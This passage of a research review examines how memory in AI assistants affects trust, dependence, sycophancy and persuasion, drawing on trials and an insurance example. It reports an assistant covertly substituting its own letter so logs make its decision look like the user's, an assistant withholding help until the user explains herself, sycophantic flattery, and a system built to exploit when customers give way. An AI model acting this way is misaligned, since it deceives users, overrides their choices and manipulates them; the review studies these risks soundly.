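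The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend. The substituted letter does not fully explain that change, since 43 per cent of those with a compliant assistant also went back to suspension. More troubling, those who got the substitute noticed so little that they rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than one that had done as they asked. This is a problem for anyone who later tries to work out who was responsible, because the log would show that the user read the letter and approved it, and the assistant's decision would look like hers.

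All of these histories came from a single long conversation, and nobody has shown that memories carried between conversations have the same effect. An assistant with only a short profile of the user might have fewer earlier positions to stick to.

If they do have the same effect, the woman's assistant could go wrong in two ways in June. One that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.6 might refuse to help her renew until she explained herself. One that behaved like GPT-5.5 would take her straight to the form and mention March only if she asked what it thought. She wants the warning and then the form. A case in *When History Overrides Intent* suggests how to provide both. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project never to supply complete code, later asked for some anyway, and was delighted when it declined. The programmer had given permission in advance, much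 as the woman did in March when she accepted the assistant's offer to warn her. An entry in a commitment ledger could record that the assistant may interrupt her once before she renews, but may not withhold the form after warning her.

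## Does shared history raise trust and dependence beyond what is warranted?

An assistant that agrees too readily does limited harm to a user who checks what it tells her. Critics of persistent memory expect users to check less as they build up a shared history with an assistant. For the critics to be right, memory must raise trust or dependence, and the increase must be greater than any improvement in the assistant justifies. Several trials now provide evidence on the first condition. The second has received much less attention, and most of the trials could not have tested it.

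### Trials that vary memory

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 UK adults in a trial of an AI assistant with and without memory. Nearly all of them went on to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The assistant had memory for 999 of them and treated each conversation as the first for the other 997.

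The memory consisted of GPT-4o's summaries of the earlier conversations. The researchers added these to the model's prompt and told it to use them. The summaries covered the user's circumstances, preferences and emotions, and any advice the assistant had given, so they contained a little of what a record of the assistant's conduct would.

The trial also varied the assistant's manner and the subject of conversation. The researchers controlled the manner with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they add to the model's internal activations to push its style in one direction. The assistant's manner ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, in which it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated government policy. The table shows how much each of the three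 factors changed people's ratings, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How people saw the assistant | Memory | Relationship-seeking manner | Emotional topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | no significant change | +7.4 | no significant change |
| Likeable | no significant change | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no significant change | no significant change | −4.3 |
| More a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 | +5.7 |
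| AI assistants seem conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 | +5.4 |

People noticed the memory, but Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, people gave an average answer of 84 with memory and 33 without. Memory led them to see the assistant as slightly more of a friend, but this effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the assistant's manner. Memory made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

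Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than those without one. A warm manner can apparently make people feel remembered even when the assistant has no memory of them. If so, the critics may be right that feeling known matters, but memory may not be the main way to produce that feeling.

The trial is still a mild test of their concern. Participants picked subjects from a menu and were paid to talk briefly to an assistant they knew they would lose at the end of the month, and none of them had a year of work stored in it. An average can also hide a minority who react strongly. But the trial does show that, at least for this model, a month of being remembered doesn't transform how ordinary people see an assistant.

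Comparing a chatbot that has memory with one that doesn't can't show whether users respond to the facts it knows about them or to the history they share with it. *Tailored to you* (2026) separates the two by testing three versions of a chatbot. One starts afresh every session, one remembers earlier sessions, and one has background information that the participant supplied before the study. If participants feel closer to the version that remembers sessions than to the one with background information, the shared history matters and not just the facts. According to the debriefing, the trial also looks at whether memory leads participants to share more intimate details or over-rely on the chatbot, for example by accepting incorrect information. Kirk and colleagues' measures of attachment include no comparable measure of over-reliance.

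*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) varied how much an assistant remembers. Forty people, 37 of them women, kept a diary with a chatbot for four months. The chatbot always had a summary of earlier conversations, and at each session the researchers randomly chose whether to give it more, up to the complete history. The extra memory raised its accuracy on standard tests of recall from 20 to 70 per cent, but users' satisfaction barely changed, with differences of less than 0.06 standard deviations.

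The researchers found that memory visibly came up, in phrases such as "as I mentioned before", only about once in 73 messages, so users mostly had no occasion to notice how well the model remembered. At those moments, the model could answer 79 per cent of direct questions about the relevant facts when given the complete history, but it brought up only 8 per cent of those facts in its natural reply. In one exchange, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, and Luke wished her a peaceful moment without naming any of it.

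When users referred to the past and Luke's reply showed that it remembered, they rated the session about half a standard deviation higher. This result rests on only 48 sessions, and those replies may have been better in other ways. The ratings also measured satisfaction rather than trust. Sumida and colleagues changed the memory from one session to the next, so every user got a mixture, and the comparison would not show any attachment that builds up over months with a better memory.

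### Feeling remembered

Users respond to the memory they think an assistant has, which may differ from its actual memory. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied what a chatbot told people about its memory. One version introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them, and the other as a friendly stranger that would forget them. Each participant used the same version on two different days, answering questions about loneliness and lost relationships in one session and about hobbies, music and cooking in the other.

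The promise of memory put people off confiding at first, but appealed to them once they had talked about something harmless. When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion. In their comments, they associated the stranger with anonymity and less judgement, and said the companion could seem intrusive. When the questions about hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more and were keener to continue with it.

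This is awkward for the simplest version of the critics' theory, in which memory leads straight to disclosure, but it fits a slower version quite well. A general-purpose assistant usually starts with recipes and spreadsheets. By the time a user mentions her marriage, she has had plenty of the low-risk conversation that made the companion acceptable. The experiment can't isolate memory, though, because the two versions also differed in whether they offered companionship, and "stranger" and "companion" are loaded words. (The stranger's promise was also not quite true. The researchers logged what people wrote to both versions, though they say they did not inspect it.)

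The best evidence on how the feeling develops comes from a much smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 university students talked to a voice assistant called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. InteLLA always had memory and opened each session after the first with a remark about an earlier one. After every session the students rated, on seven-point scales, how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were with personal subjects, how well it remembered and understood them, and how natural and enjoyable the conversation was.

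The researchers then asked which ratings predicted changes in the others at the next session. Students who had enjoyed a session, felt familiar with InteLLA, or been comfortable confiding in it rated its memory higher the next time. The memory system was the same throughout, so these ratings partly reflected the relationship. The average memory rating did not rise across the ten sessions, although InteLLA had more to remember every day.

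Feeling remembered also predicted a little more openness at the next session, and openness went with enjoyment. The effect on enjoyment is the product of the two links:

0.165 × 0.497 ≈ 0.08

So a student who rated InteLLA's memory one point higher would enjoy the next session about 0.08 points more, through confiding more. Almost none of the association between memory and enjoyment was direct. This is the order of events the critics describe, but the association is very small. It also comes only from the ratings of 24 people, and one of the two memory questions was whether InteLLA "understands me", a rating that would rise with rapport even if its recall were poor.

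An interview from the same study shows how memory lapses brought one student's trust closer to what was warranted. After InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated questions it had already asked, the student gave up on building a relationship with it and treated the sessions as speaking practice. If this is common, better memory removes one way for users to learn what kind of system they are using.

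In another comparison, *M2HRI* (2026) reports that people who met robots with and without long-term memory rated those with memory as better at recalling what people had told them, more aware of people's preferences, and somewhat more natural. None of these three ratings measured trust. The comparison shows that people can tell when a machine remembers them, as Kirk and colleagues also found, but not that they rely on it too much.

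### Weeks of use

Other trials follow people for weeks but don't compare assistants with and without memory. They can show whether long use leads to dependence, but not how much of that dependence memory causes.

In a four-week randomised experiment, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of this had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had, and those who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it. Because participants chose how much to use it, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

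*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, so participants did not choose whether to use a chatbot. Everyone in the Replika group used the same commercial app, so memory did not vary. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a greater wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

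A user's own report that an assistant is good for her is weak evidence that it is. People who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had done more good to their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on a separate scale of social health. People in the other group who attributed something like a mind to the word games also thought the games had affected their relationships more.

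The assistant's manner had clearer effects in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6 points out of 100, their sense that the assistant understood them by 10, and their self-reported reliance on it by 3. But these versions' lead over the colder ones in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

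To test for dependence in individuals, the researchers tracked how much each person liked the assistant and how sad they were to stop using it. For 23 per cent of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which is roughly the pattern psychologists see in habits people keep without enjoying them. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people with the relationship-seeking assistant also discussed emotional matters, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who discussed policy with the colder one.

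These numbers deserve some caution. The classification depends on whether each trend went up or down, and most of the average rise in sadness came in the final week, when the study was about to end. Some participants may have been sad to lose a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour. The pattern also doesn't establish dependence, because nobody tested whether these people could stop.

A shorter study comes closer to ordinary use of an assistant with memory. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of PAIR, an emotional-support companion, for 14 days. They returned about as often throughout, but their first message of each session got shorter by an estimated 3.4 per cent a day, or about a third over the 13 days after the first. Their average rating of PAIR's helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

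Critics would predict that users put in less and rate the result more highly, but the same pattern is also likely if the tool was improving or users had learned how to phrase their requests. The study had no comparison group without memory, and helpfulness ratings don't show whether the support was sound.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines conversations with people who already use AI companions. Participants often expressed dependence after they had described a problem and received sympathy. Harm to the relationship appeared together with emotional dependence 25 times, and 21 times with what the paper calls parasocial trust, in which people came to treat a companion's judgement as reliable. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. This suggests that loneliness can come before dependence, so counts like these cannot show what the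 companion caused.

### From agreeable assistants to assistants that remember

Some of the clearest evidence about misplaced trust comes from experiments on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest study, participants in three groups discussed personal decisions with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. GPT-4o actively supported the views of one group, stayed neutral with another, and challenged the views of the third. A fourth group had no AI.

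The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such situations. Even so, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their assistant as more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with either of the other two assistants.

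The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. In the statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for much of this difference, but feeling more certain did not. The sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with them.

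In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels and chose one to keep talking to. About 55 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Memory can make an assistant more sycophantic, as it did with several models in the tests of personal advice, and sycophancy makes people want to follow an assistant and return to it. Memory might therefore make people want to do both, but this is an inference from the two findings. Ibrahim and colleagues expect persistent memory to intensify the effects they found. They add that an assistant that knows a user in detail might make her feel understood even if it doesn't flatter her.

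The first step is weaker than it looks, because memory usually changes an assistant's behaviour less than the instructions in this trial did. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose the sycophantic assistant sided with users in 80 more conversations out of every 100 than the neutral one did. In the advice experiment, a memory profile added 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant increase for GPT 5.1. If the effect on advice-seeking is proportional, the 0.37 points would shrink to about 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.07 for GPT 4.1 Mini and nothing for GPT 5.1.

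Memory also affects users in ways that flattery doesn't, and some of these effects put people off. The companion that promised to remember seemed intrusive, forgetting the cat ended a budding friendship, and the man whose chatbot kept bringing up his divorce didn't like it. An argument based only on sycophancy leaves out these effects.

In the three-week trial, the researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, yet people in both the sycophantic and the neutral groups felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by. Repeated use was enough to produce this effect without memory. So if a survey finds that people who have used an assistant with memory for a year trust it more than newcomers do, memory may not be the reason. When Kirk and colleagues tested memory directly, they found a much smaller effect than the chain of reasoning predicts.

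### The April 2025 memory upgrade

The most alarming claims about memory concern mental health crises. Futurism has collected accounts from people who say their own or a relative's delusional episode began around April 2025, when ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations.

One man says his former wife came to believe she had discovered spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He spoke to another husband whose wife had developed similar beliefs, and they realised that both marriages had begun to break down after the upgrade. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine-learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about his childhood in an abusive religious community. He says that during his roughly six-month obsession with the chatbot, it took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He felt manipulated, and the only explanation he could find was its long-term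 memory.

The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o stored information across conversations to create "deeper intimacy". According to Futurism, the logs show that in Gordon's last exchange with ChatGPT, it referred to earlier conversations about his childhood and interests. OpenAI has defended its work on safety and says that its newer models are less sycophantic.

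This testimony shows how memory can contribute to a crisis. Before the upgrade, a new chat usually carried over little from the last one, so the user had to explain a strange idea again to continue it. Afterwards, ChatGPT could pick up the idea where they had left off. The Gordon logs, as reported, show that ChatGPT recalled personal history at a terrible moment, but they can't show what it would have written without that history.

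The timing proves much less. Later that month OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company had to withdraw the change, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it was "glazing" users too much. Either change, or both, could have contributed to a delusion that took hold in May. Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI have been involved in similar crises, so ChatGPT's upgrade can't be a necessary cause. The two husbands also found each other because their stories matched, and a man whose wife had fallen ill in January would have had no reason to remember the date of a software release.

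OpenAI could investigate this better than outsiders could. Only paying subscribers had the memory upgrade before June. If the flattering update reached everyone at once, the company could compare how much signs of crisis increased among subscribers and among free users before then. Suppose they rose by 5 cases per 100,000 subscribers and by 3 per 100,000 free users. Flattery and other factors the groups shared would account for about 3 of the 5, leaving about 2 for memory. The comparison would be imperfect, because subscribers probably use ChatGPT more and flattery might affect them more strongly, but it would still be far better evidence than a coincidence of dates.

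### Trust that matches reliability and trust that doesn't

If an assistant has learnt enough about a user's affairs to give her better advice, she ought to trust it more, so even a large rise in trust would not by itself show that the critics are right. The only way to tell whether her trust is warranted is to check whether what she relies on is correct.

An invented example shows why the usual questions can't do this. An assistant gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. At first she follows 70 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. A year later, two things might have happened.

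| | Right answers she follows | Wrong answers she follows | All answers she follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she starts | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| A year later, if she trusts everything more | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| A year later, if she has learnt its weak spots | 72 | 6 | 78 |

If researchers asked her whether she acts on the assistant's advice more than she used to, she would truthfully answer yes in both cases. Critics of memory fear the outcome in the second row, and its defenders hope for the one in the third. The two rows differ only in the middle column, which researchers can't fill in without knowing which answers were wrong.

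In the second row, she follows 16 more good answers than she did at the start and 8 more bad ones. If a bad answer does her less than twice as much harm as a good one does her good, she has still gained from trusting more. That is probably true for recipes, but it may well not be for insurance or tax.

None of the completed trials described above provides data for that column. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they had used the assistant's information or acted on its advice that week, which matches the table's last column. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about intentions to act. Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness and social health, and the two studies by Sumida's groups measured satisfaction, enjoyment and closeness. Only *Tailored to you* lists studying whether people accept wrong information among its aims.

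Two results come close to showing unwarranted reliance. In the four-week trial, people relied more on the versions of the assistant steered to be relationship-seeking, although they didn't find them any more helpful. In Kirk and colleagues' separate tests of the model, the same steering barely changed its scores for knowledge and reasoning but made it considerably more sycophantic, and so less reliable in that respect. Participants who discussed emotional matters also relied on the assistant 9 points more than those who debated policy, and this gap widened over the month, yet they rated it 4 points less helpful. Perhaps people have more use for advice about their own lives than for arguments about policy.

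In the three-week trial of sycophancy, people were more willing to act on advice that supported doubtful decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed this advice and found it more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other assistants' advice. That is a reason to think it was worse, but nobody scored each piece of advice as right or wrong, which would be impossible for many personal decisions.

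Thinking an assistant is competent may lead people to rely on it more than liking it does. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied an assistant's warmth and how far it took the user's situation into account. In every condition, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking to it. Of the forms of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted this reliance.

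If that holds more widely, memory is dangerous more because people mistake good recall for general competence than because they grow fond of the assistant. The woman with the insurance policy could make that mistake without feeling any affection for her assistant. To test this, researchers could give people an assistant with a flawless memory for personal details and a known rate of error on contracts, then count how many errors they catch in the first week and in the tenth. A second group would use the same assistant, with the same errors, but would have to introduce themselves again each time.

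## Do remembered personal details make an assistant more persuasive?

Persuasion involves someone with a goal, such as an insurer that wants a user to renew. This differs from the case where a user has stopped checking her assistant and may follow bad advice that nobody wanted her to follow. Memory could help the persuader in three ways. *Tailoring* fits the argument to what the assistant knows about the user. *Trust* built up over months may make her more receptive to the assistant's recommendations. *Timing* means raising the subject when she is least likely to resist, perhaps late at night after a bad day.

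Large persuasion trials have tested only tailoring, in which the model fits its arguments to the individual. Trials comparing assistants with and without memory mostly measured how people felt about the assistant, and the work on timing consists of one small experiment and a prototype. Even the evidence on tailoring is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalised a model's arguments. The main tailoring trials gave the model questionnaire answers rather than memories from months of chat.

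### Six facts in a ten-minute debate

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study. Its 900 participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each then spent about ten minutes debating an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and half of the opponents were given these six details about the person they were debating. The topics also varied in how firmly people tend to hold opinions on them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates in each.

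Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. When the opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side were 81.2 per cent higher than against a human without them. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

so in debates where one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 per cent of the time. Humans who saw the same facts did no better than humans who didn't.

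That headline figure compares a machine that has personal data with a person who has none. The effect of the data is the difference between GPT-4 with the six facts and GPT-4 without them. Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent over the human baseline. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so adding the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 per cent.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026 the journal published a correction (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*) because the calculation contained an error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the six facts may have more than doubled the odds or may have had no effect. Salvi and colleagues now say they can't tell from this comparison whether personalisation helped.

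### A much larger trial finds a small effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. British adults rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

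The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The simplest method added the participant's initial rating, and her explanation of it, to the prompt. Another trained the model further on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details. The last used a second model, trained on the same kind of data, to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

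Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real (the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64), but other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
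| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Personalising | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. By that measure, knowing the participant's views and background added about as much persuasion as one and a half more claims.

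### Why the two trials seem to disagree

After the correction, remembered personal details hardly make an assistant more persuasive. Salvi's data are consistent with a range of benefits, and the small one found in the larger trial is well within it. The benefit may still have been larger in the debates because of their format. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make very few arguments, and information about the opponent could help it choose them. A model with nine minutes and no such limit can try several arguments, and the participant's replies show which ones work. The replies also show what she thinks, so a model without a profile soon becomes as persuasive as one with a profile. Neither team tested this explanation.

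The kind of message alone doesn't explain the small effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, had already reported that tailoring written political messages to people's demographics didn't make them more persuasive, though they expected better models or methods to find some advantage. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that tailoring might help more in conversation. The large trial tested conversations, and the advantage was slight.

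A deeper reason is that tailoring helps only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose, hypothetically, that one argument moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 8, and a second argument does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone would move people by 9 points on average, and perfect tailoring would move them by 10. If the figures were 16 and 2 instead, using one argument on everyone would still give an average of 9, but perfect tailoring would give 16. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise interpret their result as a sign that people respond to political arguments fairly similarly.

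The effect of a message may vary more from person to person when it concerns a decision about their own life than when it concerns policy. Mentioning burglary, for example, will do little to persuade a customer who has never thought about it, but a lot to persuade one who lies awake listening for noises. Results about tax policy or school uniforms may therefore not apply when an assistant brings up a fear it remembers. There is some evidence against this, though. In the experiment that varied how far an assistant took a user's situation into account, about the same number of people changed their decision in every condition.

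### Out-persuading experts without a profile

An assistant may not need personal details to be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and others, compared AI models with skilled persuaders who could win cash prizes. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, the models were more persuasive than ordinary participants by 8.2 points, champion-level debaters by 4.6 and professional fundraisers by 5.9. When people could donate a £1 bonus, the model raised about 15 pence more per person for Save the Children than the fundraisers did.

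The paper describes its method without mentioning personal profiles. On political issues, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, and every conversation was between strangers. The models' main advantage was speed. They averaged 294 words a message with almost no delay, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A user who clears her assistant's memory is therefore still exposed to most of this kind of persuasion.

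Memory might help persuasion last. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. These people had no reason to hear from the persuader again. An assistant that remembers the conversation could return to the subject and build on whatever the user had conceded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

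### Matching opinions, personalities and advertisements

Remembering a user's opinions may be more useful for persuading them than remembering their personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a subject, such as the value of space exploration, with a version of GPT-5. The assistant was randomly assigned an extroverted or introverted personality and a position for or against. People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching personalities had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent and trustworthy.

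An assistant can easily seem persuasive to a user who already agrees with it. The concern is that if it uses what it knows of her opinions to agree with her on several subjects, she may then believe it on another, where it is trying to sell her something. The sycophancy tests suggest that memory can lead an assistant to agree with users, but Eder and colleagues didn't test whether the trust gained this way carries over to another subject.

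Advertising is the obvious commercial use of remembered personal details. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a model with advertisements written by people. In a study of 400 participants, copy that the model had tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism won 51.1 per cent of the choices, a statistical tie. In a second study, of 800 people, the advertisements used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, and the model's versions won 59.1 per cent. Neither study compared tailored copy with untailored copy, so neither shows that tailoring made the advertisements more persuasive. The first does show that a model can tailor copy about as well as a professional, and a model can do this for each customer at almost no cost.

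Earlier findings on whether tailored text works better are mixed. Meguellati and colleagues review four studies by Matz and others in which messages matched to a reader's psychology worked better than generic ones, and political studies in which the gain was modest. They also report that people often fail to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies. When a label points out the advertisement, people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive, which gives companies a reason to keep the label small.

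These experiments can't show whether the assistants people use today choose ads based on remembered chats. That depends on each provider's advertising rules, and users may not be able to tell from a single switch marked "memory". A user would need to know whether past chats and saved memories help select the ads she sees, whether she can turn that off and still keep memory for other purposes, and whether deleting a memory also removes it from any advertising profile, which could easily hold another copy.

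### Choosing the moment

The research system in *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows what a memory built for persuasion might contain. It sells motor insurance to 60 fictional customers, who renew every year for a decade and may have an accident or lose income between renewals. The system stores what was said, which sales strategies worked on each customer and why, how trusting and receptive the customer has become, and when they tend to give way on price.

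The method that generates the training conversations makes the idea concrete. At each turn, a program chooses among six strategies, including logical, emotional and neutral ones. If s is the strategy it has just used, the probability that it uses s′ next is

π(s′) = W(s, s′) m(s′) / Σ W(s, s″) m(s″)

W is the program's learned tendency, with this customer, to follow one strategy with another, and m is another model's estimate of how well a strategy suits the present moment. The sum runs over all the strategies. For an invented example with only three strategies, suppose the weights (W) are 0.5 for logic, 0.3 for emotion and 0.2 for neutral information. The customer then sounds frightened, and the multipliers (m) become 0.5, 2 and 1. The products are 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.05. Dividing 0.6 by 1.05 gives the new chance of an emotional appeal, which rises from 30 to 57 per cent.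 If the conversation then goes well, the program slightly raises the weight on that choice for next time.

The customers are fictional and a model wrote most of their replies, so the system's high scores for persuasive appeal don't show how many real people would renew. But the design is reasonably practical. An entry such as "gives way after reassurance" is technically part of a user profile, though it is very different from the diets and travel plans that products list on their memory pages.

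*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test on real people. Using a virtual-reality headset, 24 people each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion of theirs. In two, the model secretly or openly received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. While this was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

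Those differences are big, but they come from very few people. The version without readings also lacked the instruction to respond to the person's state, so the study can't show whether real readings persuade better than made-up ones would. After people were told about the sensors, the gap in the ratings was 0.33 points instead of 1.42. It's unclear whether disclosure was the reason, because the conversations after it always came last. There was also no clear sign that people's opinions moved any less after disclosure.

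The model in this experiment responded to a person's passing state, but it had no memory of the person and didn't choose when to raise the subject. An assistant that runs only when the user writes can't choose the day either. One with a scheduler could, and it could base the choice on its memory of when the user tends to be tired or worried. None of these experiments tests that.

### Two replies about the same policy

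There is a reasonable case for tailoring. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences suits nobody very well, and that adapting to individuals respects their right to their own values. A patient who gets an explanation she can follow is better able to judge it. Gârbacea grants that the ability to adapt to individuals also creates a risk of psychological manipulation, and the insurance case shows how close helpful tailoring can be to manipulation.

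Suppose the cover the woman doesn't need is for accidental damage and costs £80 a year, while her basic policy already covers burglary. In April she told the assistant that she has slept badly since the burglary and hates being alone in the house. In June she asks how to renew.

The assistant might say, "Before you renew, I should mention that in March we found you don't need the £80 accidental-damage cover. I know burglary worries you, and the basic policy would still cover it if you dropped the extra." Or it might say, "You've been so anxious at night since the burglary. This isn't the time to have less cover. Shall I renew everything as it is, so you can stop worrying?"

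Both replies use what she said in April. The first uses it to head off a mistake her fear could easily lead her to make, which is thinking that less cover means less protection against burglars. The second encourages that mistake without saying anything false, since she has been anxious and would have less cover.

A fair test for manipulation is whether a reply would still influence her if she understood how it was doing so. If she asked which part of the policy covers burglary, the first reply would be just as persuasive, but the second would no longer persuade her. The second is manipulation rather than persuasion because it depends on her not asking.

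The test allows an assistant to mention her fear, and even to appeal to it in selling to her. If the basic policy excluded burglary, telling her so would probably persuade her to spend more, but it would still inform her. She might also fully understand the policy and decide that the peace of mind from renewing everything is worth £80. That is her decision, and an assistant that argued her out of it would also be overstepping.

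The second reply can do harm even if its average effect is small. If it persuaded only one more customer in 200 to keep cover they don't need, an insurer with a million customers would collect an extra £400,000 a year. A system that keeps whatever wording leads to renewals could arrive at that reply by trial and error, without anyone writing it on purpose, but the company would still be responsible for setting renewals as the goal.

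An auditor could rerun the June request with only the April memory removed, to see what the assistant would have told the woman if she had never mentioned being afraid. If the warning about the £80 appears only when that memory is missing, the memory led the assistant to leave out information she needed. She can't easily run this test herself, because a temporary chat would exclude the memory from March as well as the one from April.

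## Can memory be designed to keep the record and limit the harm?

If the assistant warns the woman honestly only when it has no record of her fear of burglars, one remedy is to keep that record from the model. But the better of the two replies also used that record to reassure her. To get the benefits of memory without the harms, a designer has to decide what to store, when to show it to the model, whether a reply should mention it, how long to keep it, and who controls it.

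### Storing less

Pulipaka and colleagues think the most effective protection is to keep inappropriate memories out of the store, or at least to stop reusing them everywhere. But few memories are inappropriate in every conversation. In one of their test cases, a user who fears deep water after nearly drowning while scuba diving asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Models warned her about her phobia when she only wanted something to watch. The same memory would have been useful if she had been booking a diving holiday, and nobody can predict which request she will make when the system saves the fact.

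Opinions are easier to leave out of a profile. In another case, a famous interior designer who despises practical fabrics asks about a junior colleague's plan to put a stain-resistant sofa in a family room. Models praised the designer's taste and played down the plan. A profile that held only her profession would have given them less to agree with. She would have to restate her taste when she wanted a room designed in her own style, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

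### Filtering what the model sees

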